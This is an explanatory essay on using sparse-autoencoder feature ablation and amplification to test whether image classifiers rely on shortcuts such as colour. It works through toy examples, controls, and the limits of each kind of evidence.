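# Testing Whether a Classifier Uses a Shortcut by Editing Sparse-Autoencoder Features

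## Shortcuts, sparse autoencoders and the causal question

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers agree with a set of labelled examples, so the classifier can come to rely on any property that separates the labels in those examples. A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the classifier's makers did not want it to use.

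The standard small example uses handwritten digits. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) give one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to the digits 5 to 9, then colour 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green. A network can predict the label from shape, which is always right, or from colour, the shortcut, which is right 90% of the time. A red 3 is an aligned input, because its colour points to the correct label, and a green 3 is a conflicting input. A biased classifier is any classifier trained on data where a shortcut correlates with the label in this way, whatever rule it learned.

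The network relies on colour even though a perfect cue is available, partly because colour is easy to extract. In the digit images, colour accounts for about 25% of the variance in the raw pixels, against 17% for the low/high distinction, and Li and colleagues found that the network learns colour first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced the same preference in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied on the circle even when the square was the better predictor. Because some reliance on a correlated cue can be optimal, they measured the network's reliance against that of the statistically best classifier, and "uses colour" is therefore a matter of degree.

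### What test accuracy leaves open

A classifier that uses shape might label 90% of digits correctly whatever their colour. Another might ignore shape and label red digits "low" and green digits "high". Both would score 90% on new images with the usual colouring. If the colours were reversed, the first would still score 90%, but the second would drop to 10%.

A higher test score narrows the possible range of accuracy on conflicting inputs, but some uncertainty remains. Li and colleagues trained a network on the coloured digits, computing each weight update either from all the images at once or from random batches of 128. Both versions fitted the training images perfectly, and they scored 97.10% and 98.06% respectively on similarly coloured test images. Only a tenth of the test images are conflicting inputs, so a network that scores 97.10% overall could be correct on anywhere from 71% to 100%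 of them. For 98.06%, the range starts at about 81%. To tell the two networks apart, Li and colleagues had to look at the gradients, which are the weight changes that each image induces. The gradients still grouped the images by colour in the all-at-once network, but by digit class in the small-batch network.

A good score can even be a sign that a classifier uses a shortcut. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) flipped a quarter of the labels at random before colouring the digits, so that shape alone could reach only about 75% accuracy and colour alone could reach 90%. An ordinary classifier trained on these images scored 83.2% on similarly coloured test data and 27.3% when the correlation was reversed. When the colours in the training images were uninformative, the same method gave 74.4% and 73.8%. Anyone who judged each classifier on test data like its own training data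 would prefer the first, even though it does far worse when the correlation is reversed.

The obvious remedy is to score the groups separately. Label and colour together form four groups of digits, and the lowest accuracy among them is the worst-group accuracy. It can be far below the average outside toy data too. Pal and colleagues report that an ordinary network for recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender is the shortcut, has 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% in the worst group. But this check requires someone to suspect the shortcut already and to have conflicting inputs on hand. With medical data, often neither condition is met. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays, none of them reliable enough for the clinic. Positive and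 negative images had come from different sources, and most of the networks had learned the differences between the sources, such as the patient's pose.

Group scores also measure only the network's outputs, so they can show that colour matters but not which part of the computation carries information about it.

### Heatmaps and probes

A heatmap marks the regions of an image that most affect the classifier's answer. The simplest kind, a saliency map, uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, another common kind, uses the gradients at a late layer and gives a coarser map.

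Heatmaps do well when the shortcut has a place of its own. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier whose training images carried a marker in one corner whenever they belonged to a certain class. It scored 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones, and Grad-CAM peaked in that corner on every marked image. (It also peaked there on 92% of the clean images, where the corner held no marker.)

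A digit's colour occupies the same pixels as its shape. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on images in which each digit class had its own colour. Its accuracy was 100% on the training images and 23% on test images with the colours shuffled or inverted. The network classified a zero in the colour of the nines as a nine. The Grad-CAM map for that image highlighted the digit's strokes, but a network that had misread the shape could have produced the same map.

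Faces raise the same difficulty. Müller and colleagues made heatmaps for a classifier trained on celebrity photographs. The heatmaps centred on hair, forehead and eyes, and did not make the gender shortcut obvious. Pal and colleagues, using the same collection, saw their blond-hair classifier concentrate on the face and took this as a sign of the gender shortcut. They may well be right, since they knew the shortcut beforehand, but the map would fit age or expression equally well. The problem is worse for bird photographs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps tend to land on the head or upper body whatever the species, so they do not show whether the classifier used colour, texture or shape.

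An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input, and a probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from activations. If a probe can predict a digit's colour from one layer's activations, then that layer represents colour, but later layers may not use it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes information, a correlation between activity and the state of the world, from use, the role of that activity further downstream. Probing relies only on information, so testing for use requires an intervention.

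An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how easily evidence that a network represents colour can be mistaken for evidence that it uses colour. They froze a network trained on coloured digits and fitted two new final layers to it, one to predict the digit class and one to predict the colour, with a penalty that kept most weights near zero. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit layer relied on three and the colour layer on one, neuron 14. They interpreted this as support for separate subnetworks that model shape and colour. But the new layers are probes. They locate colour information in neuron 14 but don't show how much the original final layer relied on that neuron.

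Biased data can also make a probe's success misleading. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category can succeed by detecting which word is present, because words and categories correlate. Similarly, a probe for colour in the coloured digits could score 90% from the digit class alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

A classifier often has no single neuron for red that could be switched off to test whether it uses colour. Single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated concepts, where a concept is a property of the input that people can name, such as redness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, review the usual explanation, superposition, in which a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent redness, a closed loop and a vertical stroke. Each property needs a direction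 in a two-dimensional plane, so at least one neuron must contribute to two of them. This causes few problems as long as the properties seldom occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis, at least for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons acquired several meanings even though there were enough neurons to represent each property separately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to separate what the neurons mix. It rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of many. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this common form:

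```
f    = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂    = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁
```

Here x is an activation of the classifier. The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, adds a second offset and replaces every negative result with zero. The result, f, is a list of values, 24,576 of them in some of the SAEs that Stevens and colleagues trained, and nearly all are zero for any one input. Each hidden unit of the SAE is a feature, which many papers call a latent. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has one column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results to get the rebuilt activation x̂. For a red 3, x̂ might be four times one direction plus two times another plus the offset. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the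 part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

The loss has a squared term that penalises reconstruction error and a second term that penalises the sum of the feature values, and λ sets their relative weight. The second term can make a feature's value too low even when the property is plainly present, an effect Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. Some newer SAEs avoid this by keeping only the k largest feature values for each input and setting the rest to zero.

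Neither term contains the label or the classifier's output. An SAE learns whatever helps it reconstruct activations, so it can devote a feature to a property that the classifier represents but never uses. Barez and colleagues define "feature" more strictly, as a structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. It makes no sense to ask whether a feature matters to the output under that definition, but an experiment can answer the question if a feature is just a hidden unit of an SAE.

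Features come without labels. People usually assign one by looking for what the inputs that activate a feature most strongly have in common. Stevens and colleagues used this method to reject a label as well as to assign one. In DINOv2, a vision network trained on images alone, they found a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps, so they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazil.

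With biased data, this procedure can fail to distinguish a feature that responds to color from one that responds to digit. If low and high digits are equally common, a feature that responds only to red will have about 18 low digits among its top 20 images, because nine in ten red images show low digits. A feature that responds only to low digits will have about 18 red images among its top 20. A person looking at either set sees mostly red low digits and has only a couple of exceptions to tell the two features apart.

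### Three claims about a "red" feature

Suppose someone trains an SAE on the coloured-digit classifier and labels one of its features "red". That label could imply three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A researcher might make three claims about a feature and a concept such as colour. The first is that the feature tracks the concept, so its value is high on red digits and low on green ones. The researcher can test this by observation if the sample contains enough conflicting inputs. The second is that the feature affects the output. To test this, the researcher changes the feature's value, leaves the image alone and runs the rest of the network. The third and most demanding claim is that the concept affects the output through the feature, so that recolouring a digit changes the feature and this change moves the prediction.

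A feature can correlate closely with redness but have no effect on the classifier's output if the later layers do not respond to its decoder direction. Features that strongly affect the output can also be mislabelled. Stevens and colleagues stress that a correlation between activations and a human concept does not show that the concept drives the model's behaviour, so they suppress features and observe the result.

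An effect on the output is still not enough to show that the classifier uses colour. The feature that responds only to low digits has a correlation of 0.8 with redness in the training data, so by a loose standard it tracks red. Setting it to zero may well stop the classifier from recognising low digits. Together, these findings seem to show that the classifier uses colour, even though it uses shape. Recolouring the digits would expose the error, because the feature's activation would not change. The absence of a large effect can also mislead. If colour is spread over several features, removing one may change little even in a classifier that depends heavily on colour.

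All three claims can also hold for a classifier that is working as intended. Stevens and colleagues give the example of a feature for blue plumage in a network that identifies birds. Species differ in colour, so plumage is a legitimate cue rather than a shortcut. Müller and colleagues leave it to a person to judge whether a cue is a shortcut, because a network has only the statistics of its dataset to go on. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes this judgement as hard to make without knowledge of the domain. A single feature may even respond to both a legitimate cue and a shortcut. For example, one that responds to blue anywhere in the picture would respond to the plumage and also to the sky behind the bird.

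## How a feature is edited and what the result can show

Changing the value of the "red" feature takes only a little arithmetic, but it is harder to choose the new value and to know what a changed or unchanged label is evidence for.

### The edit, step by step

Stevens and colleagues give a procedure with six steps:

1. Run the network up to the chosen layer, take the activation x, encode it into feature values f, and decode those into x̂.
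2. Compute the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, and keep it.
3. Change one entry of f to get f′.
4. Decode f′ to get x̂′.
5. Add the error back: x′ = e + x̂′.
6. Run the remaining layers on x and on x′, and compare the outputs.

The fifth step is easy to overlook. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so if the researcher passed x̂′ straight to the next layer, the output would change for two reasons at once: the edit, and everything the SAE had lost. Adding e back removes the second reason. Written out, with dᵢ for the decoder direction of feature i, the edited activation is

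```
x′ = x − x̂ + x̂′ = x + (f′ᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ
```

The offset and all the other features cancel, so an edit moves the activation along a straight line. The SAE determines only the line's direction and how far the activation moves. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, write ablation directly in this form, subtracting the feature's value times its decoder direction.

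In the formula, any colour information that the SAE failed to capture is in e, which is added back unchanged, so ablation doesn't remove it. If the red feature should have the value 3 but shrinkage has reduced it to 2.5, ablation subtracts 2.5 units of redness and the later layers still receive the remaining 0.5. A weak effect can therefore mean either that the classifier hardly uses colour or that the SAE captured only part of the colour information.

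A vision transformer, a common kind of image network, splits the picture into patches and keeps a separate activation for each, so an edit has to specify which patches to change. Stevens and colleagues edit a feature in every patch, even when they found it by looking at a few. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) also subtracts the feature's contribution across the whole image. Editing only one patch would leave the same information available in its neighbours.

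### A classifier small enough to check by hand

In a simple example, a layer's activation h has two entries, and the final layer after it computes the score w·h with w = (2, 1). A positive score means "low digit" and a negative score means "high digit". The SAE has a colour feature with decoder direction (1, 0) and a shape feature with direction (0.6, 0.8).

On a red 3, colour has the value 3 and shape has the value 2. The activation is 3·(1, 0) + 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6), and the score is 2·4.2 + 1.6 = 10. Colour supplies 6 of the 10 points and shape supplies 4. Setting colour to zero leaves a score of 4, so the label stays "low". Someone who recorded only labels would conclude that colour made no difference, although it supplied more than half of the score.

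A red 7 is a conflicting input. The colour feature again has value 3, but a different shape feature is active, with direction (0, −1) and value 4. The activation is (3, −4) and the score is 2, so the classifier wrongly answers "low". Setting the colour feature to zero changes the score to −4, and the label becomes correct.

| Edit | Score on the red 3 | Score on the red 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
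| Set colour to zero | 4 | −4 |
| Set the active shape feature to zero | 6 | 6 |
| Erase the whole first entry of h | 1.6 | −4 |

Colour contributes 6 points to the score of each image, but removing it flips the label on only one of them. Ablating a feature turns a positive score negative when the other contributions sum to a negative number. On aligned inputs, shape and colour push the score in the same direction, so the score without colour is usually positive and few labels flip, even if the classifier relies heavily on colour.

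Researchers should report the effect of ablation on conflicting inputs separately, because a modest average effect can hide total dependence on the shortcut. Suppose a classifier always follows colour when colour and shape conflict, and colour agrees with shape on the usual 90% of test digits. Ablating colour would change only the predictions on the other 10%, all from wrong to right, so accuracy would rise from 90% to 100%. Ablation on conflicting inputs also distinguishes a feature for red from one for low digits. On a red 7, the low-digit feature is already at zero, so ablating it does nothing.

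The choice of measurement matters just as much. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide to experiments that overwrite activations, recommends at least one continuous measure that is roughly linear in the network's raw scores, which rules out probabilities. Ablating colour lowers the raw score by the same six points on both images, but if the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability falls from 99.995% to 98.2% for the red 3 and from 88.1% to 1.8% for the red 7.

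The last row of the table shows a different mistake, which is to erase everything along the colour feature's direction, here the whole first entry of h, instead of subtracting only what the colour feature added. The shape direction is not perpendicular to the colour direction, so 2.4 of the shape feature's 4 points come from the first entry. Erasing that entry removes them too and leaves the red 3 with 1.6 points. A researcher would then attribute 8.4 points to colour, which supplied only 6. An SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some overlap of this kind is normal.

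### When the later layers are not linear

In the small classifier, the contributions add up. Real networks have further nonlinear layers, so the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the activation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, predict the effect by taking the dot product of the edit and the gradient of the output at that activation. In the small classifier, the gradient is w and the prediction is exact: (−3, 0)·(2, 1) = −6. Across four language models with SAEs, the gradient gave the right sign for 91–97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe.

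Guo and colleagues explain the probe's failure with an example that closely matches biased data. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first entry predicts the output perfectly, yet editing that entry does not change the output. If every low digit were red and every high digit green, the first entry could represent colour and the second shape, and observing the network on such images would not reveal which one it used. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if natural inputs never vary along a direction, observations alone cannot determine the size or the sign of the effect of moving along it.

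One of their examples shows how misleading a ranking by correlation can be. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that their statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd was a much smaller edit, but it raised the probability to 40.3%. They chose the example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

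### What to put in the feature's place

So far "ablation" has meant setting a feature to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes ablation more generally as computing everything before a component as usual, setting the component to some value *a*, and continuing the computation. The kinds of ablation differ in the choice of *a*.

Zero ablation uses a = 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's value on a matched input, such as the same digit in green. Resample ablation uses its values on other inputs drawn at random and averages the results over many draws. Another option is to use the constant that reduces the network's performance least.

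Zero ablation measures what the feature adds when it is on, while mean ablation measures what changes when the feature no longer varies between images. Suppose the red feature is 3 on every red image and 0 on every green one, and half the images are red, so its mean is 1.5. On the red 3, zero ablation lowers the score by 6 points and mean ablation lowers it by 3. On a green 3, zero ablation has no effect, but mean ablation raises the score by 3.

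Mean and resample ablation can also disagree, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, because mean ablation averages the feature's values, while resample ablation averages the effects of those values. Suppose a later unit outputs the amount by which the red feature exceeds 2, and 0 otherwise. Setting the feature to its mean, 1.5, always gives an output of 0. Drawing 0 or 3 with equal probability gives an output of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. In this example, no image gives the feature a value of 1.5.

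Zero may be a poor replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value for a network's components, not a neutral baseline, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. *The Hydra Effect* says that zeroing a component usually takes a network outside its normal range, unless parts of the network were switched off during training.

Setting a component's output to zero can give a very different result from replacing it with its mean, as an experiment with Google's language model Gemma-2-2B shows. The experimenter trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 12 and found a feature that became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. The experimenter then looked for the attention head, a part of the network that moves information from one word to another, that drove this feature. Setting the output of head 3 to zero reduced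 the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that this head drove it. Replacing that output with its mean over the same 2,000 test sequences raised the activation by 7%, which no longer supported that explanation.

The experimenter's explanation is that the head never outputs exactly zero in normal operation, so the later computation reacts unpredictably when it does. Alternatively, the head may add a nearly constant vector that the feature needs to become active, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. In that case, the 57% reflects a real dependence but isn't evidence that the head carries information about repetition. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, and it edited a head and measured a feature, the reverse of the usual shortcut test. Still, it gives a good reason to try both zero and mean ablation. When the experimenter edited head 6, a different feature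 in the same SAE fell by about 30% under both methods, which is a much safer basis for a conclusion.

Zero is a more ordinary value for an SAE feature than for an attention head, since nearly all features are at zero on any given input. The combination can still be strange. Ablating "red" on a red 3 produces an activation with the shape of a 3 and no colour at all, whereas every real digit in the data is red or green. To imitate a green 3, the researcher would have to switch off "red" and switch on "green", which is already an edit to two features. (Recolouring the image itself avoids the problem but gives up control over what else changes.)

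### Contribution, necessity and sufficiency

The small classifier illustrates the difference between *contributes*, *necessary* and *sufficient*, which are often used as synonyms. Colour contributes 6 points to the score of the red 3. It is not necessary for the label, because the label stays the same without it. It is sufficient, because colour with no shape feature active would give 6 points and the same label. Shape contributes 4 points and is also sufficient but not necessary. On the red 7, colour is necessary for the label "low".

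Whether a feature is sufficient depends on the strength of the features opposing it. A colour feature that contributes 6 points outweighs an opposing shape feature that contributes 4, but not one that contributes 7. A claim that a feature is necessary or sufficient must therefore specify the inputs it covers, and reporting the feature's contribution is often more informative.

Testing sufficiency requires a different experiment from testing necessity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes both. To test whether the original values are necessary, a researcher can copy values from an altered input into a run on the original. To test whether the original values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, the researcher can copy them into a run on the altered input. If the original is a red 7 and the altered input is a green 7, the first test copies the colour value from the green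 7 into the run on the red 7, and the second does the reverse.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, for a simplified network, that a successful insertion test does not guarantee a successful removal test, or vice versa. The two results depend on generally unrelated quantities, and neither bounds the other without further assumptions. The paper ablates weights rather than activations, but its main counterexample easily carries over to activations. If several components each carry enough information to flip the output, inserting any one of them flips it, but removing any one of them does not.

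Suppose the classifier represented redness with three features that each added 6 points to the score, while a shape feature subtracted 4. The score would be 14. Ablating the colour features one after another would lower it to 8, then 2, then −4, so the label would change only after the third ablation. A test that ablated each feature separately would leave the label unchanged every time, and so would fail to detect that the classifier uses any of them.

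An effect this diffuse occurred in the Gemma-2-2B experiment. Ablating the five features most associated with repeated text lowered the model's accuracy at continuing a repetition by 2.6 percentage points. Ablating the top 10 lowered it by 4.7 points, the top 25 by 8.9, and the top 50 by 10.1. Ablating 50 features chosen at random lowered it by less than one point. The network used the information, but no small group of features held most of it.

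Whether a feature is necessary also depends on which SAE the researcher uses. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word. After removing each one, they read the layer's top predictions directly from the activation and checked whether the word roughly kept its rank, meaning that its new position was no worse than twice its old one. In the small language model Gemma-3-1B, the word roughly kept its rank for 91% of the features from one family of SAEs and 68% of those from another. A feature may look unnecessary because the SAE has spread the same information over neighbouring features, so finding that a feature is unnecessary is weak evidence that the classifier does not need the concept.

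### Amplification

Amplification edits a feature in the opposite direction. For a green 7, the small classifier has colour at 0 and a score of −4. Setting the red feature to 3 raises the score to 2, which changes the label to "low". This suggests that redness produces the answer "low", which is true for this classifier.

The result would look the same, however, in a classifier that had never used colour. Suppose the first entry of h had been zero for every training image. Training adjusts a weight in the final layer in proportion to the input that passes through it, so the first entry of w would keep its random initial value, unless the training method shrinks all weights. If that value were 2, adding (3, 0) to an activation would still raise the score by 6 and flip the label. Amplification therefore shows that the classifier *can* respond to a direction, but it normally does so only if ordinary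 images move the activation along that direction. Some toy networks contain features that steer the output when switched on but never become active by themselves.

Amplification also lets the researcher choose the strength of the edit. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses ablation because it "has no strength to tune". With amplification, a researcher can keep raising a feature until the label changes, and nearly any direction will change the label at some strength. Guo and colleagues measured how large an edit can be before the model's response stops being natural. When they added a direction at the scale of a feature's highest observed value, the gradient still predicted the sign of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that scale, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

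A large edit to one feature can also shrink the other components of the activation, because many networks rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer. Adding (20, 0) to the green 7's activation of (0, −4) increases its length from 4 to about 20.4, so after rescaling, the shape component is only about a fifth of its size without the edit. Some of the apparent effect of adding redness would then come from the smaller shape component.

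### Activations that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk for edits in general. It mentions experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15, but also shows that the problem can arise without extreme values. For example, if the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), an edit could combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). Both values are natural, but the result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Counterfactual ablation, which borrows values from real inputs, can have the same problem.

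The most useful example is a network with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. The third unit stays at zero on all the natural activations. Adding the average difference between the two classes changes the label from B to A for both of the class-B activations tested. The score becomes positive through the first unit for one activation, as it does for some natural A answers, but entirely through the third unit for the other. A researcher who looked only at the labels would count both results as confirmation that the network normally distinguishes the classes in this way.

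An edit can also have unwanted effects that the original test does not reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third class to the network and feed a context value into its final layer. In some contexts the edited activation still gives class A, but in others it gives the third class, which the context could not have produced without the edit.

Some departures from the natural range are harmless. In the small classifier, adding any multiple of (1, −2) does not change the score, since 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, however unnatural the activation becomes. Whether a departure matters depends on what the later layers do with it and on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their edits depart from natural activations and to repeat the edits in other contexts, but they have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

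This limitation is a problem for shortcut tests because bias in the data makes some combinations of features rare. If only one low digit in ten is green and the rest are red, few natural activations combine a low digit's shape with the absence of red. If no low digits are green, there are no natural activations to compare with the edited one, so the shortcuts most strongly correlated with the label are the hardest to test cleanly.

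### Controls

The easiest control is to encode and decode the activation without changing any feature. With the reconstruction error added back, the output must match the original exactly, and any difference is a programming error. Without the reconstruction error, the same run measures how much of the classifier's behaviour the SAE preserves. If accuracy drops sharply, the full set of features is missing something the classifier uses, and a feature edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use the shortcut. Grant and colleagues found that reconstructed activations from one transformer layer differed measurably from natural ones even when no feature had been edited.

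An edit's effect also needs a baseline, because removing any active feature disturbs the network somewhat. Cho and colleagues compared each single-word feature with a random feature from the same SAE whose average value when active was within a factor of two of the single-word feature's. In 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests, ablating the single-word features lowered the network's score for the matching word more than ablating the controls did. A shortcut test should also match how often the features are active, because a feature active on half the images has far more chances to change labels than one active on 1%.

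Matching does not catch everything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some large ablation effects in language models to features that cancel each other. Suppose two features contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3), which sum to (10, 0). Ablating the first leaves (5, −3), so the second entry is now −3 where the original activation had 0. Later layers may react strongly to this new value, and their reaction reflects how the SAE divided up the activation rather than what the classifier had been using.

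Between 38 and 106 features in each model were most prone to this, about 1% of those ever active. They accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportionate share of total ablation importance, and they rarely reappeared when the SAE was trained again. Repeating the test with a second SAE is therefore a worthwhile precaution, though it takes more work than the other controls. The second SAE may have no direct match for a feature, because one SAE can split a feature that another keeps whole, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* also tries to rebuild the original feature's contribution from up to eight features of the second SAE.

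A dose curve plots the classifier's score over a series of edits instead of a single one. On the red 7, lowering colour from 3 to 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0 gives scores of 0.5, −1, −2.5 and −4. The score falls steadily and the label flips when colour drops below 2, well inside the natural range, as expected if the classifier relies on the feature. If the output stays flat over all the values that real images produce and jumps only at several times their maximum, the edit has probably triggered something that ordinary images never do. Real networks can have thresholds, so an uneven curve does not prove an artefact, but where the jump falls relative to natural values helps distinguish the two.

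An edit's effects on unrelated classes show whether it has damaged the network more broadly. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "sand" feature in a network that labels each region of a photograph. The network then relabeled the sand regions as "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for other regions mostly stayed the same. This is a good result, but it comes from inspecting an image, not from measuring error rates over a whole dataset. Ablating a feature cannot affect an image on which the feature is already zero, so this check is informative only where the feature is active. Adding many images without sand would make the edit look precise without testing whether it is.

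### Which claims an edit supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Association concerns what occurs together in observed data. Intervention concerns what happens, on average over some inputs, when a researcher changes something. A counterfactual concerns what a particular output would have been if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

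Applied to the "red" feature, their scheme gives roughly the following.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is high on red digits | Colour is readable from the feature | Whether later layers use it |
| Ablation lowers the score on a test set | The feature affects the score under this edit, on these images | Whether other features could do the same work |
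| Amplification flips the label | The direction is a means of controlling the output | Whether the classifier normally uses it |
| Ablation flips the label of one red 7 | The feature made the difference in this run, relative to zero | Whether this holds for other images |

Joshi and colleagues list calling a component "necessary" on the basis of an ablation among the common overstatements. They treat "without this component, the output would have been different" as a counterfactual claim, and argue that supporting it requires a model of the system that specifies what stays fixed when the component changes.

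This objection seems too demanding for an ordinary image classifier. Such a network normally classifies images without randomness, and the researcher has all its weights. Running it on the same red 7 with the feature set to zero therefore computes the counterfactual exactly, and the network's computation determines what stays fixed. The objection still holds in two respects. First, the result depends on the replacement value, so a feature may be necessary when compared with zero but not when compared with its mean. Second, the result concerns only the feature. The claim "this 7 would have received another label if it had been green" is about the concept, and the researcher cannot tell from the weights which activation a green version of the image would have produced.

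Their point about amplification is harder to reject. Steering a network along a direction shows only that the direction is what they call a control handle. To conclude that the network represents a concept and computes with it, the effect should also carry over to other data and be specific to that concept. A single direction may mix several concepts, or steering along it may work through a route that the network does not normally use.

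The name of a feature needs its own evidence. Joshi and colleagues argue that a label such as "honesty" belongs to a feature only relative to the examples used to assign it. If the honest texts in that set are also formal, "formality" fits equally well. Ablation alone cannot show which label is right, because the edit to the feature's value is the same under either label.

Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of neural networks. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Leaving out cases that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowered the figure to 47%. The models agreed only moderately about how strong a claim was, and the survey did not test whether the findings were true.

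The same work offers a checklist for researchers to state what quantity they measured, compare the level of the method with the level of the claim, name the alternatives they have not ruled out, and list what they varied to test robustness. One ablation would not be enough for the claim "The classifier uses colour" to meet this checklist. A researcher would come much closer by writing "Setting this feature to zero lowered the score for 'low' by 6 points on red 7s, and doing the same to matched random features lowered it by less than 1", provided they had also tried replacing the feature's value with its mean and had said whether other features might carry colour too.

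## Toy models in which the right answer is known

If ablating the "red" feature of a trained classifier changes nothing, the classifier may ignore colour, or the feature may have been the wrong one to edit. Toy models remove this uncertainty because researchers choose the variables and can read from the weights which direction represents each one. They can then check a feature's label exactly.

### Thirty-two variables in eight dimensions

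The most direct test of this kind comes from Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 numbers into an activation with 8 entries and then rebuild the original 32:

```
h = W x
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)
```

Each variable is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that represents variable i. Errors on the first variable have the largest weight in the loss, and the weight falls by 10% with each later variable. After training, the network represented the first 22 variables well and dropped the 10 least important, whose columns shrank almost to zero.

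This network outputs the variables themselves, so it uses every variable it represents, although it is not a classifier and has no shortcut. If ablating the feature for a represented variable leaves the output unchanged, the test has produced a false negative.

Bal trained two SAEs on the activations, each with 128 features. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature values, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 13. On average only 1.6 of the 32 variables are on at once, so the k = 13 SAE had far more active features than there were active variables to represent. It reconstructed the activations much better, with a squared error of 0.0003 against 0.0106, but its decoder directions matched the true ones much worse. Bal treats it as the degraded SAE, and reconstruction error alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

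For each of the 22 variables, Bal found the feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to the variable's direction, ignoring the sign. (A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite.) A cosine of 0.90 or more counted as a match. Bal then tested ablation and amplification on every pair of variable and feature. For ablation, Bal turned on only that variable, ablated the feature, and divided the drop in the variable's output by the average change in the other outputs. For amplification, Bal turned the variable off, forced the feature to a fixed value, and measured the rise in the variable's output.

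With k = 4, the median ablation moved the intended output 169 times as much as the other outputs, but ablating 2 of the 22 features had no effect. With k = 13, ablating 17 of the 22 had no effect. In every such case, the feature was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained its variable, so ablation replaced a zero with a zero.

Only one of the 17 matches, at 0.92, passed the 0.90 bar. The 17 were just the best matches available, but Bal's abstract incorrectly presents them as up to 77% of the features that passed. Bal later retrained everything with deterministic code, and the degraded SAE turned out quite different.

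| SAE | Variables matched at 0.90 or above | Matched feature never active |
|---|---|---|
| k = 13, first run | about 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 best matches |
| k = 13, second run | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| k = 4, first run | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| k = 4, second run | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

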